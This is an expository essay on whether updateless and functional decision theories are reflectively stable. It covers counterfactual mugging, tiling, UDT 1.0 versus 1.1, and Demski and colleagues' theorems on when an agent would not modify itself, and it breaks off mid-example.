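# Whether updateless and functional decision theories are reflectively stable

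## Updateless and functional decision theory, and what stability means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choices. The two dominant theories are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). A CDT agent takes the act that would cause the best results, while an EDT agent takes the act it would be gladdest to learn it had taken. The two agents choose differently in some unusual cases, mostly ones where someone has predicted what the agent will do. But both are *updateful*, meaning that they adjust their probabilities to everything they have observed before they compare their options.

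Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed leaving out that adjustment, an idea that became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In its later form, the agent keeps its *prior*, the probabilities it assigned before taking its observations into account, and follows the *policy* that looks best by that prior. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed a closely related theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

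A decision theory is *reflectively stable* if agents that follow it would not choose to replace it with another, given the chance. An agent that can edit its own code or build other agents has that chance, and a CDT or EDT agent would sometimes want to take it. Supporters of updateless and functional decision theory think an updateless agent never would, and they consider this an advantage over CDT and EDT.

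### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) retells it with small sums. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows these rules and trusts Omega. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

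Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and brings in nothing. An updateful agent now gives probability zero to the tails branch, where agents that pay receive $100, so it keeps its money. Its desires and its understanding of the rules are the same as before. It has only learned how the coin landed, and it knew before the flip that it might learn this.

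So an updateful agent that hears of the game early enough would want to bind itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party. In his version, Omega asks for $100 and may pay out $10,000, and the agent agrees to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses. Paying Omega then costs less than refusing, and the agent has an expected gain of $4,950. But Nesov also rules out this solution by having Omega appear only after the coin has landed, and an updateful agent that hasn't already signed a contract refuses to pay.

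This clash is usually called dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if, given an early chance to commit, it would ever strictly prefer a choice other than the one it would make in the moment. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* gives a matching ideal for plans, which is that an agent can rationally choose a plan in advance if and only if it can rationally carry it out. An updateful agent fails to meet this ideal when the plan is to hand over the $10, because it could rationally choose the plan but not carry it out.

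Dynamic inconsistency in particular choices can easily lead an agent to replace its whole method of choosing, which makes that method reflectively unstable. An agent that can edit its own decision procedure can rewrite itself before the flip into an agent that pays, without help from a third party. If it cares only about expected dollars, it should be willing to spend up to $45 on the rewrite. It would then have used its original decision theory to decide to abandon that theory.

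According to LessWrong, a CDT agent wants to bind itself only if it gets the chance before Omega scans or copies it, because only then does binding itself cause a different prediction. If the offer comes between the scan and the coin flip, the CDT agent declines it. An EDT agent accepts at any time before it learns the result, provided it regards its decision as correlated with Omega's simulation. An agent of either kind that suspects it might be the simulation can end up paying without any commitment.

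### Successors and tiling

The *successor* of an agent is the agent it would turn itself into or build. Forum writers call a CDT agent's successor "son of CDT". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows that an agent with a flawed decision theory would not necessarily repair it, and that a CDT agent's successor would not be an updateless agent.

Their example is a CDT agent that will soon face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before it is copied, the agent can see that any edit to its code will carry over to the copy. Rewriting itself to cooperate therefore raises its payoff from 1 to 2, so it does. If it hasn't made the edit by the time the copy exists, it no longer sees any point in doing so, because editing one of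 the two has no causal effect on the other. The copy reasons the same way, and both defect.

In general, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to make all later choices by their causal consequences as judged at the time of the rewrite. The rewritten agent does well against predictors who examine it afterward and badly against those who already had their information. Soares and Fallenstein call the second kind of case retro blackmail. A researcher has the agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent still has time to rewrite itself so that it never pays, and the researcher could predict this rewrite from the original code. The CDT agent doesn't make the change, because the prediction is based on the original code and nothing the agent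 does now can affect it. On one way of drawing the causal graph, it would even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten this way.

The literature also often uses the word *tile*. A property of an agent tiles if earlier stages of the agent do not want to change it in later stages, so that it repeats like a pattern across a floor. Demski and colleagues describe this in terms of trust, where one stage trusts another if it would not modify it given the opportunity. They add that trust is always relative to a list of available modifications, so an agent can trust itself when the only modifications available are bad ones. They also note that a desirable property rarely tiles alone, because any other properties that the argument for its survival relies on must survive too.

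Not everyone agrees that a rational agent has to be stable in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they criticize CDT because its followers should abandon it as soon as possible. They report that some causal decision theorists, among them Burgess and Joyce, accept this consequence and say that temporal inconsistency is rational. Whether UDT is reflectively stable is a separate question, so a person could agree with Burgess and Joyce and still think that it is.

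### Two versions of UDT

Dai's original proposal, now UDT 1.0, picks one action at a time. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, the agent's response to an observation *o* is

$$\pi^*(o) = \underset{a \in A_o}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_p\left(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\right)$$

Here *a* ranges over the actions open to the agent when it observes *o*, *u* is its utility, and the expectation uses the prior *p*. The condition after the bar is "I respond to *o* with *a*". EDT's formula is the same except that the agent also conditions on *o* having happened. The UDT agent uses *o* only to find out which of its responses it has to decide now.

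In counterfactual mugging, *o* is Omega's request after the coin lands heads. The agent compares "I respond to this request by paying" with "I respond to this request by refusing". Although it has seen the coin, it averages the payoff of each option over both results of the flip. Paying averages $45 and refusing averages $0, the same as before the flip, so it pays. A contract or a rewrite of itself would only have made it do what it does anyway, so an updateless agent seems to have no reason to bind itself.

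Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose that on tails Omega pays out with probability *q* to agents that would pay and with probability *r* to agents that would refuse. Paying then has the higher expected value whenever 0.5 × $100 × (*q* − *r*) exceeds 0.5 × $10, that is, whenever *q* exceeds *r* by more than ten percentage points. The other possibilities in the agent's prior can matter more than Omega's accuracy. Commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", who pays only people that would have refused Omega. If No-mega pays $100 and the sums above stay the same, it is worth being an agent that pays Omega only if the chance that No-mega is the one who appears is less than 9 in 29. An updateless agent's answer to Omega may therefore depend on the prior probability of No-mega, even if the agent never meets No-mega.

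Dai's own presentation is about programs. The agent is an algorithm that receives an input, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The world is a program, or a collection of possible programs, that calls this algorithm at various points. For each output the agent asks how the programs would run if its algorithm returned that output on that input, and it returns the output that leads to the runs it likes best. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this out as a sum

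$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

where *U*(*E*) is the utility of a joint history *E* of all the programs, and *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that they would follow this history if the algorithm answered input *X* with output *Y*. Dai calls *M* a "mathematical intuition" and assumes that the agent has one, since how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that one has not worked out was an open problem.

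An updateless agent can still learn from experience. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn and earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Averaged over all possible orders, the best rule is to set the probability of red to the share of red balls among those that remain, as a Bayesian who updates after every draw would. The agent's prior therefore already favours a rule that uses the evidence. Updateless and updateful agents behave differently only where the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

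However, Demski and colleagues use a two-button game to show a defect in UDT 1.0. An experimenter has the agent press a red or green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it press again. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. The agent remembers these rules throughout.

Pressing green both times is best. But on its second turn, a UDT 1.0 agent chooses only its response to "this is the second turn" and relies on its prior to predict the other press. Suppose the prior treats the two presses as independent and gives probability *r* to red on the other one. Pressing red is then worth $5 × *r* and pressing green $10 × (1 − *r*), so the agent presses red whenever *r* is above 2/3. If it gives red the same probability on the first turn, it presses red then too, collects $5, and its prediction comes true.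 The problem disappears if the experimenter doesn't tell the agent which turn it is. The two situations then look the same to the agent, so a single choice covers both, and it presses green.

Dai had expected UDT 1.0 to handle such problems automatically. Because a UDT 1.0 agent accounts for the logical correlations between its decisions in different situations, he assumed that choosing each action well would produce the best overall strategy. He then found an apparent counterexample. Correlation helps with the buttons, since an agent certain that its two presses will match should press green. But it doesn't help when the best plan requires different choices. For example, two copies of an agent might be placed in a red room and a blue room, and rewarded only if one presses button A and the other presses button B. UDT 1.0 doesn't specify which copy should press which button.

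Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy in one go:

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_p\left(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\right)$$

where Π is the set of all policies. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then looks up what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. With the buttons there are four policies to compare, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent takes the one that is green on both turns, whatever it previously expected of itself. In the two rooms it can pick "A in red, B in blue" as a single item.

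UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ even when the agent keeps its memory. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees a coin land and then chooses $10 or $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it that sees the opposite result chooses differently. A UDT 1.0 agent may choose $10, but a UDT 1.1 agent always chooses $20.

A UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red on one turn would, if it heard of the experiment beforehand, want to rewrite itself to press green on both. Demski and colleagues conclude that wherever such coordination problems arise, UDT 1.0 agents have an incentive to modify themselves toward UDT 1.1. So the claim that UDT is reflectively stable is at best true of UDT 1.1, or of UDT 1.0 in a world without these problems.

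### How functional decision theory compares

Yudkowsky and Soares start from calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that add 6288 and 1048 will both display 7336, though neither affects the other. If one imagines the sum coming out differently, one has to imagine both displays changing. An FDT agent thinks about itself and anyone who accurately predicts it in the same way, as two places where one function gets its value. The rule is

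$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a\right)\right)$$

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* a graph of what depends on what, *x* the observation and *V* the value of the outcome. The underlined expression names a variable in the agent's world model that represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure on those inputs. The *do* operator, which Judea Pearl devised for causal reasoning, sets that variable to *a*, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves everything else unchanged. A CDT agent applies the operator to its physical act, so the prediction stays fixed, while an FDT agent applies it to the output of the procedure, so the prediction changes along with the act.

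FDT is updateless in how it handles observations. When a CDT agent observes *x*, it conditions its probabilities on *x*, whereas an FDT agent leaves its probabilities unchanged and switches to the variable for its procedure's output on *x*.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case where this matters, a transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave A behind. The agent sees that B is full. A CDT or EDT agent conditions on this, compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for B alone, and takes both. An FDT agent considers what follows if its procedure outputs "one box" when it sees that B is full. With 99% probability the predictor foresaw this and the agent gets $1,000,000; otherwise B is empty and the agent takes the $1,000 in A. The average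 is $990,010. If the procedure outputs "both boxes", B is almost always empty and the average is $11,000. So the FDT agent takes only B. One formula in this part of the paper lists the full box as a given, but the calculation beneath it includes the cases where B is empty, and FDT's answer depends on including them.

As published, the FDT rule is closest to UDT 1.0. Both score a single action as the response to a single observation, using probabilities that are not updated on that observation. They differ in how they handle the supposition that the agent takes an action. A UDT agent conditions on it, as an EDT agent would, while an FDT agent intervenes on a graph to set a variable. Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, says that Dai does not endorse the graphs and hopes for a form of conditioning that works under logical uncertainty. The graphs are also the weakest part of FDT by its authors' own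 account, since the rule takes the graph *G* as given and nobody has a general method for constructing it.

Unlike UDT 1.1, FDT's printed rule does not compare whole policies. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that does, and that the choice matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. "Several agents" has to be read broadly to cover LessWrong's problem of the coin and the $20, where the only other party is a simulation of what the same agent would have done. The version in the footnote is close to UDT 1.1, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory. Stability depends more on the version than on the name, because an FDT agent that follows the printed rule is exposed to the same coordination traps as a UDT 1.0 agent.

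### The informal argument for stability

Demski and colleagues informally describe UDT as doing what you would have wanted to commit to if you had thought of the situation in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that FDT agents act as they would ideally have precommitted to act, so they don't need precommitments.

Suppose a UDT 1.1 agent considers turning itself into some other agent. By its own standard, the change is worth making only if it raises expected utility under the agent's prior. The replacement would affect the world through what it did in each situation it met, and a list of what it would do in each situation is a policy. The agent has already compared all the policies by that same standard and is following the best one, so a replacement can at most do equally well. This remains true as observations come in, because the agent keeps using its original prior and ranks the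 policies as before. An updateful agent's ranking shifts with each observation, which gives it a reason to restrict its future choices.

The argument is short because most of it follows from the definition of UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues have turned it into theorems. It assumes a fair environment, later selves that share the earlier self's correlations and values, and a prior that the agent is right to trust. It also assumes that the agent has some way of handling mathematics it has not worked out, has enough computing power to find the best policy, and commits early enough for the commitment to count.

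## Proofs that an updateless agent would not modify itself

When Demski and colleagues wrote *Understanding Trust* in March 2025, they knew of no published theorem showing that UDT tiles, although the theory was more than fifteen years old. They present three short theorems, with a variant in an appendix, and call them preliminary mathematical sketches. They wrote the paper for ILIAD, an AI alignment conference. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the organizers published nine workshop papers as a trial because the field had nothing like an academic journal.

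Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that reason by formal proof. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only after proving that an action meets some criterion. To approve a successor of the same kind without checking each of its steps, such an agent would have to reason that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem blocks this reasoning because it implies that a formal system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. A commenter under *Seeking Collaborators*, a LessWrong post about tiling research, has lost interest in the logical approach because the probabilistic results seem strong enough and require solutions that look less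 suspicious.

### Self-modifying actions and the effective policy

A proof that an agent would not modify itself requires a precise definition of self-modification. Demski and colleagues treat a policy as a set of *policy-points*, each pairing one observation with the agent's response to it. A self-modifying action forces some of these points, meaning that the agent will respond to those observations as the action specifies, regardless of what it would otherwise have done.

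Counterfactual mugging gives a small example. An agent learns the rules of the game at a terminal where it can change its own code. We call this observation the offer. The agent can wait, or it can edit itself so that it will pay if Omega requests $10. Later, if the coin lands heads, it observes Omega's request and can pay or refuse. The formalism counts memory as part of an observation, so if the agent remembered what it did at the terminal, there would be a separate request observation for each thing it might have done. To avoid this, we assume that by the time of the request it remembers the rules but not what it did.

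Every self-modifying action *a* has a look-alike, *â*, which appears the same to outsiders but changes nothing inside the agent. Demski and colleagues imagine a robot that rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron, and another that only pretends to. In the example, the agent could type the same keystrokes with the keyboard unplugged.

Given a policy π that responds to *o* with a self-modifying action *a*, one can write down a policy that has the same results without the edit:

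$$\mathrm{elim}(\pi, o, a)(o') = \begin{cases} \hat{a} & \text{if } o' = o \\ a' & \text{if } (o', a') \in \mathrm{mod}(a) \\ \pi(o') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here mod(*a*) is the set of policy-points that *a* forces. The new policy pretends where the old one edited, and gives the forced responses of its own accord. Repeating this step until no self-modifying actions remain yields the *effective policy*, eff(π). For the agent at the terminal there are six policies:

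| At the offer | At the request | Effective policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | pay | wait, pay | $45 |
| wait | refuse | wait, refuse | $0 |
| pretend | pay | pretend, pay | $45 |
| pretend | refuse | pretend, refuse | $0 |
| edit | pay | pretend, pay | $45 |
| edit | refuse | pretend, pay | $45 |

In the last row the agent's own rule is to refuse, but the rule never takes effect because the edit has overwritten it.

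This account of self-modification is limited to edits that always work and that only force particular responses. An edit can't change the agent's policy in a way that depends on what the policy currently is. The effective policy must also exist and be unique, which rules out endless loops of edits and pairs of edits whose result depends on which runs first. A self-modifying action therefore can't change something the agent did earlier. Demski and colleagues say they are not convinced that they have handled this in the best way. Demski reports in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) that a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the separate class of self-modifying actions and treats every action as having some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers this an incremental improvement.

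### Fairness and the theorem for UDT 1.1

No agent can be stable in every environment, since an environment might simply punish agents for staying as they are. Any tiling theorem therefore seems to need a premise that excludes such cases. The general idea goes back to Yudkowsky's work on an earlier theory in 2010. It is fair to punish agents for walking east, because they can walk another way, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python. Demski and colleagues turn this into an assumption they call Policy Fairness. For any policies π₁ and π₂,

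$$\mathrm{eff}(\pi_1) = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_1) = \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_2)$$

Two policies that produce the same behaviour have the same value. In the table, "edit, refuse" and "pretend, pay" have the same effective policy, and both are worth $45.

Theorem 1 is that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. To prove this, let π be any policy that contains a self-modifying action. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains none, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) then have the same expected utility, so the agent can do equally well without modifying itself.

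The word "strictly" matters here because four rows of the table tie at $45. The theorem shows that a UDT 1.1 agent has no positive reason to make the edit, but it doesn't rule out the agent choosing a tied row that includes it. If typing the edit lowers the payoff at all, "wait, pay" has the highest payoff.

An updateful agent would rank the six rows the same way at the offer, because the coin has not yet landed. But it can't count on "wait, pay", because it will refuse when the request arrives. Only the rows where it refuses of its own accord are open to it, and of those only the one with the edit is worth $45, so it strictly prefers to edit itself.

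This result depends on the fairness premise. Suppose that Omega changes the rules and pays the $100 only to agents that have edited their code. "Edit, refuse" is still worth $45, but "pretend, pay" now loses $10 on heads and wins nothing on tails, which averages −$5. The best the agent can do without an edit is to refuse and get $0, so a UDT 1.1 agent would edit itself. The next section discusses whether premises of this kind exclude too much.

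Policy Fairness is also an assumption about the agent's beliefs, because its expectations are taken over the agent's own prior *p*. An agent in a fair world might believe that the world rewards code written in Python, and could then strictly prefer to rewrite itself. An agent that wrongly believes its environment is fair will not modify itself and will do worse as a result. The theorem concerns whether an agent would want to change, not whether it would benefit from changing.

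Theorem 1 covers large changes as well as small ones, because a single self-modifying action can force responses at any number of observations. In this formalism, an agent that replaced its whole decision procedure would be forcing its response to everything it might later observe. So the theorem bears on reflective stability in the full sense, which is whether an agent would replace its decision theory with another.

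### Why choosing everything at once proves too little

Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying. A tiling theorem should explain how one stage of an agent can trust another, and in UDT 1.1 no stage has to. The agent chooses its responses to the offer and the request together, in a single maximization, so at the offer it has already worked out what it will do at the request. Even if it repeats the calculation at each observation instead of saving the answer, it does no real reasoning about its other stages.

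They also consider the picture unrealistic. An agent with two possible responses to each of thirty observations already has more than a billion policies. Powerful agents can't compare complete policies in one big computation, and have to do some new thinking when a situation arises. There is also a technical difficulty, because UDT 1.1 conditions on the agent's entire policy as a table, which nobody can write out in the ordinary way when there are infinitely many observations.

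This complaint draws on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean Principle*, which requires a tiling result to allow for the possibility that the trusting agent can't predict what the trusted agent will do. The trust has to come from more abstract knowledge of what the trusted agent is like. For example, people who hire a chess player stronger than themselves can't predict the player's moves, since otherwise they wouldn't need the player, but they can have good reason to expect the moves to be good.

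UDT 1.0 is a better candidate for a Vingean result because it decides on one response at a time and can be uncertain about its responses to other observations. That uncertainty also makes it harder to prove stable. Suppose that, at the offer, a UDT 1.0 agent gives probability *s* to paying at the request if it doesn't edit itself. Editing is worth $45 for certain, while waiting is worth $45 × *s*. If editing is free, the agent strictly prefers to edit unless *s* is exactly 1. It has this preference only because it doubts that it would pay without the edit. But the edit would accomplish nothing, because when the request came, an unedited agent would compare $45 with $0 and pay anyway.

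### A theorem for UDT 1.0 that nearly assumes its conclusion

Demski and colleagues first deal with this by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. Write π₀ for the policy the agent in fact follows, set out as a table. For any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_0)$$

must imply, for every observation *o*,

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = \pi(o)) \ge \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = \pi_0(o))$$

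If another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy must also look at least as good, on its own, as the agent's corresponding response. This condition rules out an agent that presses the red button twice because it expects itself to press red, since pressing green twice is a better policy but neither green press looks better on its own.

Theorem 2 is that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold. If it did strictly prefer a self-modifying action at some observation *o*, its actual policy π₀ would include that action at *o*. By Policy Fairness, eff(π₀) is as good as π₀. By Policy Coordination, the response of eff(π₀) at *o* must then look at least as good as the self-modifying action. But that response is not self-modifying, which contradicts the strict preference.

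In the example, Policy Coordination requires *s* to be 1. Suppose the agent's actual policy is "edit, pay". The policy "wait, pay" is equally good as a whole, so waiting must look at least as good as editing, which means that $45 × *s* must be at least $45. The theorem therefore assumes away the agent's doubt about itself, a criticism that Demski and colleagues make themselves. The agent's trust in itself isn't based on anything it knows about how it makes decisions, and they call the premise that it believes its own decisions to be good "bold and unjustifiable". Some assumption about coordination is unavoidable, because a UDT 1.0 agent in a real coordination trap does have reason to modify itself. But Theorem 2 includes no reasoning by the agent that leads from a description of its decision procedure to confidence in its decisions.

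### A theorem in which the agent reasons about itself

Theorem 3 supplies some of that reasoning, in exchange for five assumptions. Let *o* be the observation at which the agent could modify itself, *ō* the observation at which the modification would take effect, and *ā* the response it would force there. In the example these are the offer, the request and paying. It helps to abbreviate the agent's expectations:

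$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

$$V(a, a') = \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a \,\wedge\, \pi^*(\bar{o}) = a')$$

*V*(*a*) is the value the agent expects if it does *a* at *o*, and *V*(*a*, *a*′) is the value it expects if it also does *a*′ at *ō*. *A* is the set of all actions, and *A*₋ₘ is the set of actions that are not self-modifying.

The first assumption, *Limited Self-Modification*, is that any self-modifying action *m* forces exactly one response. The action can't force its own policy-point, and the response it forces can't be self-modifying.

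*Fine-Grained Fairness* applies the fairness idea to single actions:

$$V(m) = V(\hat{m}, \bar{a})$$

Modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to and then giving the forced response anyway.

The other assumptions concern what the agent knows about its later choice. They refer to that choice by description, without assuming that the agent has worked out which action fits the description. Let *J* be the description "the response to *ō* that belongs to the best pair of actions", and *K* the description "the response to *ō* that looks best by itself":

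$$J = \underset{a' \in A}{\operatorname{argmax}} \max_{a \in A_{-m}} V(a, a') \qquad K = \underset{a' \in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(\bar{o}) = a')$$

*Faith in Joint Argmax*, in the form that the proof uses, is

$$\max_{a \in A_{-m}} V(a, J) \;\ge\; \max_{a' \in A} \max_{a \in A_{-m}} V(a, a')$$

The right-hand side is the value of the best pair, found by trying every pair. On the left-hand side, the agent supposes only that it will respond to *ō* with whatever belongs to the best pair. The agent must expect at least as much from this as from the best pair itself.

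Under *Action Coordination*, the agent is certain that the response that looks best alone is also the one that fits the best joint plan, so *p*(*J* = *K*) = 1.

Finally, *Knowledge of Decision Procedure* means that the agent is certain it will follow UDT 1.0 at *ō*, that is, *p*(π\*(*ō*) = *K*) = 1. The agent may still not know which response UDT 1.0 will pick.

The proof is a chain that begins with the value of the self-modifying action and ends with the value of the best action that is not self-modifying:

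$$\begin{aligned} V(m) &= V(\hat{m}, \bar{a}) \\ &\le \max_{a \in A_{-m}} V(a, \bar{a}) \\ &\le \max_{a' \in A} \max_{a \in A_{-m}} V(a, a') \\ &\le \max_{a \in A_{-m}} V(a, J) \\ &= \max_{a \in A_{-m}} V(a, K) \\ &= \max_{a \in A_{-m}} V(a) \end{aligned}$$

Fine-Grained Fairness gives the opening equality. The next two lines need only the definition of a maximum. Pretending is one of the non-self-modifying actions, so the best such action does at least as well as pretending. The forced response is one possible response to *ō*, so the best response does at least as well as the forced one. Faith in Joint Argmax then lets the agent replace the best response with a description of it. Action Coordination replaces that description with the one that UDT 1.0 acts on. Since the agent is certain that it will act on this description, this last condition adds no information, and Knowledge of Decision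 Procedure allows the agent to drop it.

With the numbers from counterfactual mugging, every line of the proof comes to $45. When offered the edit, the agent reasons that it will use UDT 1.0 to answer the request, that UDT 1.0 will pick the answer the best plan requires, and that this answer is worth as much as the best plan. The edit would therefore add no value. The agent does not need to know that the answer will be "pay" to reason this way, so Demski and colleagues count the result as Vingean.

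Their appendix contains a variant with a stronger assumption about coordination, that the agent is certain that learning its response to one observation would never change its best response to another. The game with the red and green buttons always violates this assumption, because the best press is whichever color matches the other press. Action Coordination is easier to satisfy. It holds in the button game as long as the agent's prior probability of red on the other press is below 2/3, since green then looks best both alone and as part of the best pair. Demski and colleagues prefer the version in the main text, but the variant has a slightly stronger conclusion, that a modification is never better than its own look-alike.

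### What the assumptions leave out

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction to a single forced response is severe. It also makes Theorem 3 less relevant to reflective stability than the theorem's wording suggests. An agent that replaced UDT with another decision theory would change its responses to many observations at once, and Limited Self-Modification excludes that option from the start. Theorem 3 shows that the agent wouldn't want to change one response. The two theorems that allow larger changes involve no serious reasoning by the agent about itself.

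Demski and colleagues think future work could loosen the restriction a good deal, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because the consequences never end. So any realistic theorem about such agents will probably still include some limit on changes that affect infinitely many policy-points.

Another difficulty is that the assumptions nest one expectation inside another. The description *J* mentions the agent's own expected values, and the agent must then form an expectation about what happens if it acts on *J*. Its probability distribution must therefore assign probabilities to statements about itself. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz worked out in 2013 how far this is possible without contradiction. *Seeking Collaborators* describes a related tool, the reflective oracle, which Jessica Taylor,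 Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed so that Bayesian agents could have hypotheses about themselves and others like them. It assumes "a sort of 'prophecy'", in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including those that use the same power. No real agent can do this, and Demski and colleagues say the same about the 2013 framework. Rebuilding Theorem 3 inside that framework would therefore make the theorem more rigorous but hardly more realistic.

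Demski and colleagues also consider Faith in Joint Argmax rather strong. It requires the agent's expectation to be at least as high as the actual value of the best option. A weaker and reasonable assumption would be that the agent knows, in the abstract, that choosing the best option gets the best available value. They compare meeting the stronger requirement to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean Principle, since the agent needn't know its future action but must estimate the action's quality as well as if it did.

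The assumption fails if we change the example so that the calculation at the request is hard, and the agent at the offer is only 80% sure it will recommend paying. The agent is still certain that it will follow the recommendation, but it now expects only 0.8 × $45 = $36 from doing so, while an edit that forces it to pay is worth $45. It therefore prefers the edit by $9, even though it knows and trusts its own decision procedure. An agent with unlimited computing power would never be in this position. The theorem still holds if the agent is overconfident. An agent that expects $50 from its later choice satisfies the inequality and does not modify itself, whether or not that estimate is accurate.

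The follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which postdates September 2025 and shows no sign of peer review, tries to weaken this assumption. *Tiling Without Omniscience* starts by allowing a shortfall ε, so that the agent's expectation from its later choice may fall below the value of the best pair by up to that amount. Faith in Joint Argmax enters the chain only once, and the steps after it are equalities, so the shortfall passes through unchanged:

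$$V(m) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_{-m}} V(a) + \varepsilon$$

In the example, ε is $9, exactly how much the agent would pay for the edit. If the agent is also unsure about Action Coordination or its own decision procedure, similar error terms add to the total.

To make the errors shrink, the follow-up uses a kind of learning agent from a 2023 paper by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. The agent faces its choices over many rounds and tests hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a promised payoff. The follow-up claims that the average error over all rounds so far tends to zero. An average can tend to zero while large errors still occur now and then, and in those rounds the agent could still want to modify itself. If the best pair of actions is better than the next best by a definite margin, the proportion of rounds in which the agent chooses the best pair approaches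 100%.

The follow-up needs new conditions to achieve this. One option is to assume that the agent's responses to different observations are independent and that one action is best whatever happens elsewhere. This excludes many of the cases in which updateless reasoning is interesting. Alternatively, the agent can commit to exploring by trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but ever more rarely. It doesn't have to try irreversible edits, because by Fine-Grained Fairness it can learn an edit's value by pretending to make it and then giving the response it would force. But an agent that faces its choice only once can't explore, and standard counterfactual mugging involves a single coin flip. The follow-up also keeps the rule that a modification forces only one response.

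### Where this leaves functional decision theory

Nobody appears to have proved a version of these theorems for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue informally that FDT agents don't need to bind themselves, and both *Understanding Trust* and its follow-up deal only with UDT. The proofs may not carry over to FDT, despite its similarity to UDT, because the published FDT rule picks single actions and evaluates them by counterfactuals rather than by the conditional expectations UDT uses.

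Soon after the FDT paper came out, Vladimir Slepnev, who has written about UDT for many years, objected that FDT chooses single actions. He called it a downgrade because choosing whole policies was the improvement that turned UDT 1.0 into UDT 1.1. He also rejected the footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that choosing whole policies matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Soares replied that he knew of no case where it mattered that didn't involve some coordination between agents. He added that much of what people used to credit to choosing policies comes from not updating on observations, as when an FDT agent refuses blackmail because of the effect its refusal has in worlds where nobody blackmails it.

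Another participant in the discussion then produced a case with one agent and a predictor. The agent will learn a fact that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and will then take action 0 or action 1. The predictor knows the agent's code and estimates *x*, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if the fact is 0, and *y*, the probability that it does so if the fact is 1. The agent's payoff is

$$x - 100\,(x - y)^2$$

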